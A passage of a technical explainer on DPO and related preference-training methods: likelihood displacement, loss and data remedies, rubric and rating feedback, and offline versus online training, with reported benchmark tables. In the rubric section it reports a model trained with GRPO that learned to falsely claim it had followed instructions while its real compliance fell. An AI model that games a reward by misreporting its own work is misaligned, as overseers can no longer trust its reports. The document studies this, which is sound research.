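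They also report that 45.5% of pairs in a common dataset violate their condition. The average reward gap, divided by a beta of 0.1, was only 0.20, so the gap itself was 0.02. If that gap is taken literally, raters would pick the chosen answer 50.5% of the time. More likely, the reward model's scores are on some other scale, and the 45.5% is roughly the share of pairs in which the reference model assigns the rejected answer a higher probability. Often this may be only because the rejected answer is shorter, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

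### Changing the loss or the data

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving the chosen answer:

DPO loss − weight × log policy(chosen)

With a weight of 0.1, the total loss for the pair at the start of this section is 0.958 when the chosen answer rises to 0.03 and 1.015 when both answers fall, which reverses the ranking of the two outcomes. Any weight above about 0.05 would do this. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. However, it adds another setting to tune and pulls the model towards copying the chosen answer, which is a problem when that answer was only the better of two bad ones.

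Filtering the data raised refusal rates there by more than the supervised term did when Razin and colleagues trained with DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell, as they had with the full dataset. Computing the scores takes only one pass over the data for each model, but discarding at least 85% of the comparisons is a substantial loss, especially if people made them. Filtering also removes the pairs that seem best suited to precise control, in which the two answers differ only in the trait the developer wants to change.

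DPO also avoided displacement when the researchers trained on human-labelled answers from various other models. Offline data can therefore be safe if the two answers in each pair differ enough. Sampling new answers during training, another proposed remedy, does not guarantee that difference, because a model that nearly always refuses will mostly produce pairs of refusals.

Ren and Sutherland suggest making the rejected answers less unlikely before DPO begins, by first fine-tuning the model on both answers in each pair. They compared this with fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, using two language models as judges:

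| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training makes the model slightly worse at first, and the measured size of the later benefit varies between judges. The method makes sense when both answers are reasonable, but it would be a strange choice for safety data, where it means training a model to give harmful answers and then relying on DPO to undo that.

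Other remedies change the objective. Yang and colleagues' method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from the gap between the implicit rewards, so that the policy has to widen it further before the loss becomes small:

margin = gamma × ( 1 / ref(chosen) + 1 / ref(rejected) )

With the preferred gamma of 0.25, the margin for the worked pair would be 18.75. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the formula gives an extremely large number. The weight w would then stay at 1, and that constant push produced gibberish in the 2023 paper, so a working version presumably rescales the probabilities.

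To test CPO with poor reference models, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from part of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of conversational answers, with an adjustment for length:

| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
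| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly did better than DPO, although the damaged reference model also lowered its win rate, which had been 34.0% with an undamaged one and the same judge. With undamaged reference models and an earlier judge, CPO led DPO by only 26.6% to 25.1%. The comparison did not include RLHF, so it can't show whether RLHF would have done better with a bad reference model. Gamma also needs tuning, since the win rate was 26.3% at 0.15 and 32.6% at 0.20. CPO's loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can put the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one while both lose probability to other outputs.

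Some methods act on displacement more directly. *ACPO* puts an asymmetric constraint on the loss so that most of the optimisation pressure falls on the rejected answer, which kept the chosen answers' implicit reward fairly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with other measures of drift and derives a condition that such a measure must meet to resist displacement. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, with less displacement and over-optimisation. But meeting the condition may not be enough to resist displacement, and the main experiments cover one model and one dataset. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead of the objective. It attributes squeezing to errors that grow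 fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and its optimiser penalises that curvature.

### What to monitor during a run

The standard DPO code already computes the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers separately, as Lambert shows, so logging both requires no extra computation. The gap between them would look healthy in every failure described here, but if the chosen reward is falling along with the rejected one, displacement has begun. It also helps to log the share of pairs in which the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, preferably measured per token so that length doesn't dominate the comparison.

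An average doesn't show whether probability fell sharply for a few tokens or slightly across the whole answer, and the two may mean different things. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. The regularisation term it proposes kept the chosen answers' likelihood roughly steady under DPO.

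Neither number shows which answers are gaining probability. To find out, a developer can score a fixed set of answers from outside the training data at intervals, much as Ren and Sutherland did. The set should include paraphrases of the chosen answers and answers with the opposite meaning. The log-probability of the model's most likely tokens is also worth tracking, because a rapid rise suggests squeezing.

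Lambert writes that the exact practical impact of displacement is not well known. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer recordings of real speakers to its own output. DPO with a beta of 0.1 lowered the likelihood of every recording they checked, and the word error rate rose from 3.87% to 4.59%. Two losses that score each answer separately, APO-zero and NCA, raised the likelihood of nearly all the recordings and brought the error rate slightly below 3.87%.

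Likelihood is not always a good guide, although the results so far suggest that it is. In other settings, the likelihood of the expert speech rose while intelligibility got worse, or fell while intelligibility improved. A falling chosen reward is a reason to stop and generate some answers, and the test prompts should also cover behaviour that the pairs were never meant to change. In the refusal experiment, a simple check would have been to send the model unsafe requests at each checkpoint and count how many it refused.

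## What feedback richer than a binary choice adds

A binary choice doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was, in which respects, at which point in the text, or why. A better loss or closer monitoring can change how DPO uses a comparison, but neither can recover this missing information. Raters and automated judges can supply any of it.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and developers can build that number from almost any kind of feedback. A rating can be the reward itself, or a reward model can learn to predict it. Developers usually combine separate scores for several qualities in a weighted sum. If the feedback covers single steps or sentences, they assign each score to the last token of that step or sentence, so training can treat good and bad parts of one answer differently. A written critique takes more work, because a model must first turn it into a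 score or a verdict. A rubric lists criteria for one particular prompt, and a judge model checks the answer against each criterion. An automatic check such as a unit test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

### Changing a trade-off without new labels

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Answer A gives full instructions without any precautions, B gives instructions with precautions, and C says to call a pest controller. Raters score each answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for harm, and the developer sets

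reward = help − lambda × harm

| Answer | Help | Harm | Reward, lambda 0.25 | Reward, lambda 1 | Reward, lambda 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each value of lambda makes a different answer the best. A developer who finds the trained model too reckless can raise lambda and retrain without rescoring anything.

With lambda at 0.25, the same scores give three DPO pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. At a lambda of 1 the first two labels are wrong, and at 2 all three are. A developer who kept the scores can relabel every pair with a few lines of code, but one who kept only the pairs would need raters to compare the answers again, because the labels don't show which of them would flip. The flexibility therefore comes from having the scores, not from reinforcement learning as such.

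In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write long answers to factual questions, using separately weighted reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Cutting the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made the answers 46% longer. The share of passages that the relevance model accepted fell from 63.7% to 42.5%, while the share of sentences that the accuracy model accepted rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, even though the weight on accuracy had not changed. Changing the weight on one quality can therefore affect others.

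Relabelling for DPO can also be fully automated. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions, and a judge model scored two answers per instruction on every item. Where code could test an item exactly, the result of that test also counted. The researchers took a weighted average of the scores, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and ran DPO on them. Training took about three hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Judging took more computation because the judge gave 25 scores per item to reduce noise, but the weights in the average could be changed without repeating it.

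### Ratings against comparisons

Researchers originally asked for comparisons because people find absolute scores hard to give. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that reliable scores for summaries are difficult to collect because a summary's quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness at once. Raters may also use the same scale differently, with one giving a 3 where another gives a 4, even though both would choose the same answer.

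*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the feedback format matters by collecting ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then compared the two answers on a six-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons therefore pick up small differences that a five-point rating misses.

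Comparisons still contained some noise. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raw comparisons scored only 0.489. Agreement rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread opinions or no clear winner. The helpfulness ratings scored 0.791. The 0.878 figure somewhat overstates agreement on comparisons, because the filtering removed many of the hard cases.

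Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of feedback. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher:

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4% |
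| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The margin version requires a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The weighted version instead multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the training uses all the information in it. The extra detail improved results by about two percentage points at most, and rating five qualities did slightly worse than rating one.

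Annotators also wrote down why they preferred an answer. A judge model trained to write this kind of justification before giving its verdict was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one trained to give only the verdict. The result rests on about 6,600 free-form examples, so it is weak evidence against critiques in general, but reasons appear harder to use than scores.

### Feedback on parts of an answer

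Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the exact passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or false, and had the same annotators compare pairs of answers. Each task took about six minutes per question. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the errors being defined more concretely. Rater noise is therefore a good argument against vague overall scores, but a precise question about one answer can be easier to judge than a choice between two long ones.

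Human raters compared the resulting models on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on marked errors on 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on comparisons on 49 (24.5%), and rated the rest as ties. This difference could easily be chance. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer lead in completeness, 19.5% to 9.5%, and its answers contained fewer factual errors.

Another of their experiments comes close to isolating the value of knowing where a fault lies. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity score as the reward. One version received the score at the end of the text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the score. These rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the second version received no extra judgement of the text as a whole. It still reduced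 toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the first version, and its text was more fluent. Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and the GPT-2 texts were at most 48 tokens long.

Binary comparisons can also produce token-level rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product of an answer's token probabilities into a sum, so its implicit reward has one term per token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, trained a model with DPO and used these terms as rewards for PPO, along with a score for the whole answer from a small reward model. These are the win rates of Llama-3-8B models on two automated tests of conversation, adjusted for length or style:

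| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| PPO with one reward per answer | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| PPO with token rewards from DPO | 27.0% | 20.3% |

No rater had marked any tokens, so some of the benefit of detailed rewards may come from better use of ordinary comparisons. On the first test, a variant of DPO gained nearly as much without reinforcement learning.

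### Rubrics

Most recent work on richer feedback uses rubrics, because language models can write them and check them without human raters. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. If a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), the reward is

( sum of weight × mark ) / ( sum of weights )

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has an essential criterion with weight 1.0, an important one with weight 0.7 and an optional one with weight 0.3. An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Such a check ignores how the model reached its answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, researchers have used rubrics to penalise faulty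 reasoning that a check of the final answer would accept.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on several rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
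| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer alone gained nearly 8. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. In the rubric runs in this table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of using the weighted sum, so the rubric seems to have helped mainly as a guide to what the judge should look for. Gunjal and colleagues did not test whether DPO could use the same rubrics equally well.

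Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, did test this. Their reward model, ReVeR, separates hard rules from graded principles. The reward is the number of rules that an answer meets plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so no amount of good style makes up for a broken rule. The judge can run a program to count words or letters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two versions of ReVeR and on two older rubric-based reward models, once with DPO and once with GRPO. For DPO, each reward model picked the best and worst of eight sampled answers. These are the average scores on tests of instruction following and chat, where the original model scored 53.9:

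| Reward | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ReVeR, first version | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 |

DPO did at least as well as GRPO with every reward, even though it was trained only on which answer was better. Reducing detailed scores to a ranking did not measurably hurt performance here.

Learning from stored pairs may even have helped DPO when Rubric-ARM supplied the reward. Under GRPO, the model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It did so explicitly in 56 of 541 answers, compared with 1 for the original model, while its rate of fully following the instructions fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Under DPO, the same reward raised that rate to 73.9%. DPO probably avoided the problem because the original model almost never made such claims, so the stored pairs gave it little chance to learn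 them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which introduced Rubric-ARM, also reports good results with DPO and slightly better ones when DPO is repeated over several rounds.

DPO also benefited from better labels in other studies. Checklist labels raised the model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Labels from the same judge without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%. But an ordinary reward model did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar experiment with models that handle images, in which choosing pairs by rubric raised the average score from 81.1 to 82.7, while choosing them by outcome alone lowered it to 75.8. The researchers consider this an indirect use of rubrics and suggest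 GRPO as the next step, but Liu and Wang's results cast doubt on a large gain from that step.

Training a model to imitate answers written with a rubric's guidance works less well than rewarding it with rubric scores. In *CriPO* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on such answers left the model below its starting point on most benchmarks, while GRPO with rubric rewards gained four to five points. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) spreads the rubric scores over the tokens of each answer before GRPO uses them, which gives more detailed feedback than any ranking can.

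### How DPO can use more than a ranking

Amini and colleagues add the strength of a preference to DPO by subtracting an offset from the gap between the implicit rewards:

−log sigmoid( gap − offset ), with offset = alpha × log( score of chosen − score of rejected )

With alpha at 1 and a score difference of d, the pair's weight in the first update is d / (1 + d). A difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.75 and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.09, whereas standard DPO starts both pairs at 0.5. The loss still keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, so an offset doesn't solve the problem of unanimous labels.

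The offset helped most when data were scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, standard DPO barely reduced a model's toxicity, while the offset version nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs the two were much closer. On Reddit summaries, where the offsets came from human scores, the offset version won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each win rate comes from only 100 prompts, so most are compatible with no difference. Wang and colleagues also found almost no benefit with a 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with standard DPO, 52.6 with a margin added and 52.9 with weighting by strength.

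Ties are another kind of feedback that standard DPO can't represent, and developers usually discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with older models that give ties their own probability. In one of these, two answers with equal rewards tie half the time. If their rewards differ by 2, the better answer wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is lowest when the rewards are equal, so training keeps the odds between the two answers at their original value.

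Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. They used pairs that an automatic score or an earlier DPO model rated as nearly equal, rather than asking people to label ties. Adding these pairs to standard DPO, with a winner assigned to each, made the results worse. The new losses avoided this and kept the policy closer to the reference model. Ties therefore seem more useful for limiting drift than for improving answers.

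DPO can handle several qualities at once if a separate scorer is available for all but one of them. Suppose raters compare answers only for helpfulness, and the developer has a harm score for each answer. The gap in the combined reward is the gap in help minus lambda times the gap in harm. Rearranging this and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

−log sigmoid( implicit reward gap + lambda × ( harm(chosen) − harm(rejected) ) )

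Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) uses this idea. In the wasp example, A is 2 points more helpful than B, so the model predicts that 88% of raters would choose A. But A is 4 points more harmful. With lambda at 1, the average loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is −2, so the policy learns to favour B even though most labels favour A. Changing lambda requires another training run but no new labels.

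Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels need a different loss, because there is no second answer to compare. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a running estimate of the KL divergence, z, in place of the missing answer. If L is the log of the answer's probability relative to the reference model, the KTO loss with default weights is

1 − sigmoid( beta × ( L − z ) ) for a thumbs-up

1 − sigmoid( beta × ( z − L ) ) for a thumbs-down

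Under KTO, making an approved answer more likely counts as progress only if its probability rises by more than the policy's general drift. A KTO model trained on pairs split into single labelled answers scored 53.5% on a test of school maths, compared with 40.0% for a DPO model trained on the intact pairs. When trained on only one answer from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0%. In another experiment, it outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers and gave the rest more weight.

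One explanation is that KTO largely ignores examples that the policy gets badly wrong, many of which may be labelling mistakes. DPO gives such examples its largest weights. But KTO can also ignore examples that are difficult but correct. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compares KTO with a similar loss that sets z to zero, and finds that one is clearly better on each dataset, but which one depends on the dataset.

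Binary Classifier Optimisation (BCO) instead trains the implicit reward to classify answers as approved or not. Its loss is −log sigmoid( implicit reward − d ) for a thumbs-up and −log sigmoid( d − implicit reward ) for a thumbs-down, where d is the midpoint between the average rewards of the two groups. For one approved and one rejected answer to the same prompt, the sum of the two losses is always greater than the pair's DPO loss, so a low BCO loss guarantees a low DPO loss. Unlike KTO, BCO gives full weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong. Either method can also use ratings if the developer sets a threshold for approval, but this discards much of the detail in the ratings.

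If every stored answer has a numerical score, a developer can drop the preference model altogether and minimise

( implicit reward gap − score gap )²

In the wasp example, with lambda and beta both set to 1, training with this loss would multiply the odds of B over A by about 7.4 and then stop changing them. A direct method can therefore use all the information in ratings, weighted qualities, rubric totals and automatic checks, at least for the stored answers, whereas standard DPO reduces them to a ranking.

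Feedback on single sentences or tokens is harder to use, because all these losses use only the total for each answer. Critiques must first be converted into another form, for example by having someone correct the faulty passage and then treating the corrected answer as chosen and the original as rejected. The two answers then differ only where the fault was, but training on such similar answers may carry a high risk of likelihood displacement.

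## When the model must be trained on its own new answers

Richer feedback on stored answers can't correct faults that appear only in new ones. DPO changes what the model writes, so the stored pairs resemble its current answers less and less as training continues. Suppose a model opens most answers with an apology, and the pairs teach it to answer directly. After some training it rarely apologises, but it may now invent figures. The stored pairs contain no examples of this fault because the model didn't have it when the developer collected them, so more training on them won't correct it. In online training, the invented figures would appear in the next batch of answers, where a reward model or an automatic check could penalise them.

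### What the stored answers have to cover

Song and colleagues prove two bounds that show how much depends on coverage when the stored answers come from the reference model:

DPO: shortfall ≤ k × C(all policies) × √error

Online RLHF: shortfall ≤ k × C(nearby policies) × √error

The shortfall is the difference between the best possible value of reward minus KL penalty and the value the trained policy achieves. k is a constant. The error is the average squared error of the learned reward, explicit or implicit, on answers sampled from the reference model. C is the largest value of policy(y) / ref(y) over all answers y and all policies in the group. A large C means some policy in the group often gives an answer that almost never appears in the data.

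For DPO, the group includes a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so C is 1 divided by that answer's probability. If the probability is 10 to the power of −100, C is 10 to the power of 100, and the bound is useless however small the error. For RLHF, the group includes only policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R / beta, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. If R is 1 and beta is 0.1, the limit is 20, and a policy that always gives one particular answer is within it only if the reference model gives that answer with a probability of at least 1 in 485 million. Song and colleagues concede that C can still be very large for nearby policies, and their theorem shows only that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's.

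They use an example with three answers to prove that DPO needs the wider coverage. The reference model gives only the first two answers, each half the time. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the implicit rewards of both are 0.01 too low. The gap between them is still exactly right, so the error doesn't affect the DPO loss. But the policy now gives these two answers only 90.5% of the time, and gives the third answer the other 9.5%. The similar example from Xu and colleagues relied on unanimous labels, whereas this one works even when DPO has learned the rewards almost perfectly.

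RLHF avoids this mistake if its reward model's scores are limited, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. An implicit reward has no such limit because it is the logarithm of a ratio that can grow or shrink indefinitely.

Song and colleagues also tested a compromise, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which uses the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new answers from the current policy. Nobody has to judge the new answers, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up. Some of the benefit of online training therefore comes from measuring the policy's drift on new answers, even without new judgements.

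Poor coverage doesn't always lead to bad results, because the model uses the same parameters for every answer. Song and colleagues describe a simple linear model in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers in the stored pairs and raises the probability of a better answer missing from the data. A real model may generalise in the same way, but we can't tell from the loss whether it has.

### The same loss with different sampling

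Bounds like these describe the worst case. To measure the gap in practice, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* used the IPO loss in both offline and online training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled four public datasets in place of human raters. In offline training, the policy learned from these pairs directly. In online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new answers from the current policy, so the online method had no extra information from the large model. Online training still did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tuned settings only for offline training, which should have favoured the offline method.

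They then saved every pair from the online run and trained the starting model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. In random order, the same pairs worked hardly better than the ordinary offline pairs on most datasets. Light shuffling did little harm, and performance fell only when the shuffling was more thorough. This suggests a pair is most useful when it compares answers the model might write at that point in training.

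Training on better answers didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When both answers in every pair came from the final online policy, which was far better than the starting model, offline training improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. This is another reason not to judge a DPO run by its accuracy on stored pairs.

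Coverage explained more in some cases. The shuffled data came close to matching online training on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, and also when the researchers replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. On two of three tasks, the shuffled data came closer to online training as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, while ordinary offline pairs caught up more slowly. However, a developer has to run online training first to get the shuffled data.

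*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested when fresh answers matter by training language models towards artificial goals based on length. It controlled how old the answers were by sampling between 64 and 256 at a time while updating the policy on 64 at a time. When the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the reference model rarely gave, PPO learned faster from fresher answers. When the goal was an answer of average length, which the reference model already gave often, freshness made little difference. Freshness mattered most when the preference data consisted mainly of answers much shorter than the reference model's.

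Online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO when the best answers were rare, and all the methods did about equally well when good answers were common. Tajwar and colleagues warn that online DPO won't always beat PPO. They suggest it did well here because it trains on answers the model currently gives, and the DPO loss quickly moves probability from the worse answers to the better ones. A developer can estimate the likely benefit of online training beforehand by sampling answers from the reference model and checking how many are already good.

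### Repeated DPO on safety and code

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a reward model or a test separates the better answers from the worse ones, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The process then repeats, with the trained model as the new reference model.

Their safety experiment started from Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on general instructions. If both answers in a pair were safe, the label favoured the more helpful one. Otherwise it favoured the safer one. Separate models then judged the results, scoring helpfulness relative to an existing model at zero:

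| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same fine-tuning, then one round of iterative DPO | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Same fine-tuning, then four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Same fine-tuning, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

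The fine-tuning helped DPO by making the reference model's answers more like those in the pairs. Iterative DPO reduced the mismatch further and produced a model as safe as PPO's but much less helpful. Fresh answers can't explain the difference in helpfulness, since both methods used them.

Filtering the stored pairs also made offline DPO safer. After the same fine-tuning, removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised its safe-answer rate to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Removing pairs with two safe answers as well raised the safe-answer rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86. The drop is unsurprising, because pairs with two safe answers were the only ones whose labels rewarded helpfulness. Filtering could therefore bring offline DPO close to PPO's safety, but not while keeping PPO's helpfulness.

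On general dialogue, the average score from an independent reward model was 0.611 for offline DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Training on fresh answers therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than iterative DPO's in 36% of comparisons, worse in 28%, and tied in the rest.

The largest differences were in programming. CodeContests is a set of competition problems, and the 10@1k score allows 1,000 attempts at each. The model's programs run on the example tests in the problem description, and ten of them then go on to the hidden tests. The score is the share of problems solved:

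| CodeLlama-34B | 10@1k |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass over correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the DPO model often wrote meaningless code. Iterative DPO avoided a total collapse but still left the model much worse than before. On APPS, the other programming benchmark, iterative DPO slightly lowered the same model's scores at all three difficulty levels, while PPO raised them.

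Labelling errors can't explain this, because running the tests gives nearly perfect labels. One possible cause is that some of the chosen answers didn't come from the model. It often failed to write a correct program in five attempts at an APPS problem, and Xu and colleagues then used a correct solution from the dataset instead. Another is that iterative DPO generates new answers only between rounds, whereas PPO does so for every batch. The comparison changes too many things at once to show whether the DPO loss itself is unsuitable for code.

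### Separating the loss from the sampling

Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by running the DPO loss with different sampling schedules and comparing it with GRPO. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked each final answer, and each DPO pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair consisted of the best and the worst. They trained separate models for the two tasks:

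| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, synchronised every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

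On maths, GRPO did not clearly differ from any of the DPO runs that used fresh answers, since the standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points. Offline DPO improved a little over half as much as online DPO. Its pairs came from the starting model, so it lagged because the answers became outdated, not because they came from an unrelated model. Much of the gap that people attribute to the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning therefore comes from using old answers instead of fresh ones.

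The chat results are less consistent. Online DPO was ahead of GRPO on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, GRPO was ahead when GPT-4o judged the answers, as in the table, but online DPO was ahead when an earlier version of GPT-4 judged them. Both methods were well ahead of offline DPO on both tests with either judge. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and the researchers also considered length when choosing which version of each model to test, so length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

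Semi-online training is attractive in practice because the copy of the model that writes the answers can work through many prompts in parallel before its next update. How long it can go without an update depends on the task. Updating it every 100 steps worked for maths but was too unstable for chat, where 32 steps made up a full pass over the prompts.

DPO also becomes less stable when it is trained online. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their DPO runs often diverged suddenly. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. On maths, answers could also become extremely short and less accurate if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed quickly. The log-probabilities of the chosen answers did not fall much, so likelihood displacement was less of a problem and adding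 a supervised term to the loss did not help.

Training a model on its own new answers can still weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. After training on chat and maths prompts together, Math500 accuracy was 57.3%, and the Arena-Hard score rose to 57.1, higher than after training on chat alone. The choice of prompts and rewards can matter as much for controlling a model's behaviour as the choice between DPO and GRPO.

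### The limits of exploration

Online training can learn from a good answer only if the model writes one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |

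If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and gets 16 tries, all 16 fail about 85% of the time. The model then learns nothing from GRPO, and online DPO has no correct answer to pair with an incorrect one. Problems that the model always solves are equally uninformative. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half the maths prompts in each batch for these two reasons.

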